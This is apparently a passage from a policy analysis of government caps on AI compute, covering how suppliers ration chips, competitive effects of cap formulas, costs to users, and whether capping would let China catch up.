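AI companies already ration inference. Chip designers decide which customers to supply first when chips are scarce, and cloud companies limit how many chips a customer can rent. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models off-peak. A government could build on these systems, and because there are so few companies, it could quickly cover most of the world's computing power.

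The companies that would ration computing power also compete with their customers or invest in them. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models, and Nvidia has invested in some of the developers that buy its chips. If either could decide how strictly to apply a cap, it could favor itself or its partners and present the decision as compliance. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting a public formula, requiring the supplier to apply it to its own use, and letting customers appeal.

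The formula for a cap would affect competition. A 15% limit on capabilities research would have allowed OpenAI the equivalent of about 261,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI about 92,000, preserving OpenAI's advantage. A fixed limit for every company would narrow the gap but give each one a reason to split its research among subsidiaries. The effects also depend on which uses are limited. Limiting laboratories' internal use could leave more chips for customers, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, while limiting customers' use could leave the strongest models mainly to the companies that made them.

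### Cost to users

A cap on inference for customers would restrict supply when demand already appears to be growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for capacity. If both trends continued for a year, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise 2.9-fold, and prices for large models would rise. Ordinary users would shift to smaller, cheaper models, while companies with valuable uses, such as programming, would pay for the best ones. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens.

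With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, a cap that removed 10% of it would set users back about a month, and a cap that removed half would set them back almost seven months. These delays would affect everyone, including hospitals and safety researchers, unless the cap exempted them. Each exemption requires someone to check what the customer is doing, which brings back the privacy problem. Caps on internal research avoid much of this burden, though users would still get better models later than without a cap.

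### Displacement abroad

If one country limits its laboratories, others may catch up. Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland favors pausing AI research immediately, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks a domestic limit alone would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China.

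Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can afford to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. The 15% cap gives a rough test of this. If laboratories in both countries now use 64% of their computation for capabilities research and only the American ones cut it to 15%, the United States would still have

9 × 15 ÷ 64 ≈ 2.1

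times as much computation for that research. This margin is much thinner than nine to one. Smuggling or rented foreign chips could reduce it further, and China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies continued to compete with one another.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer advances to steal. A domestic cap would therefore slow China too, although by less if Chinese laboratories depend mainly on their own research. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

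Caps on customers' use of models would be easier to escape than caps on frontier research. A company that could not buy enough inference from an American provider could run an open-weight model on foreign chips, probably with weaker safeguards. It would lose some performance, but for many tasks a model a few months behind the frontier is good enough.
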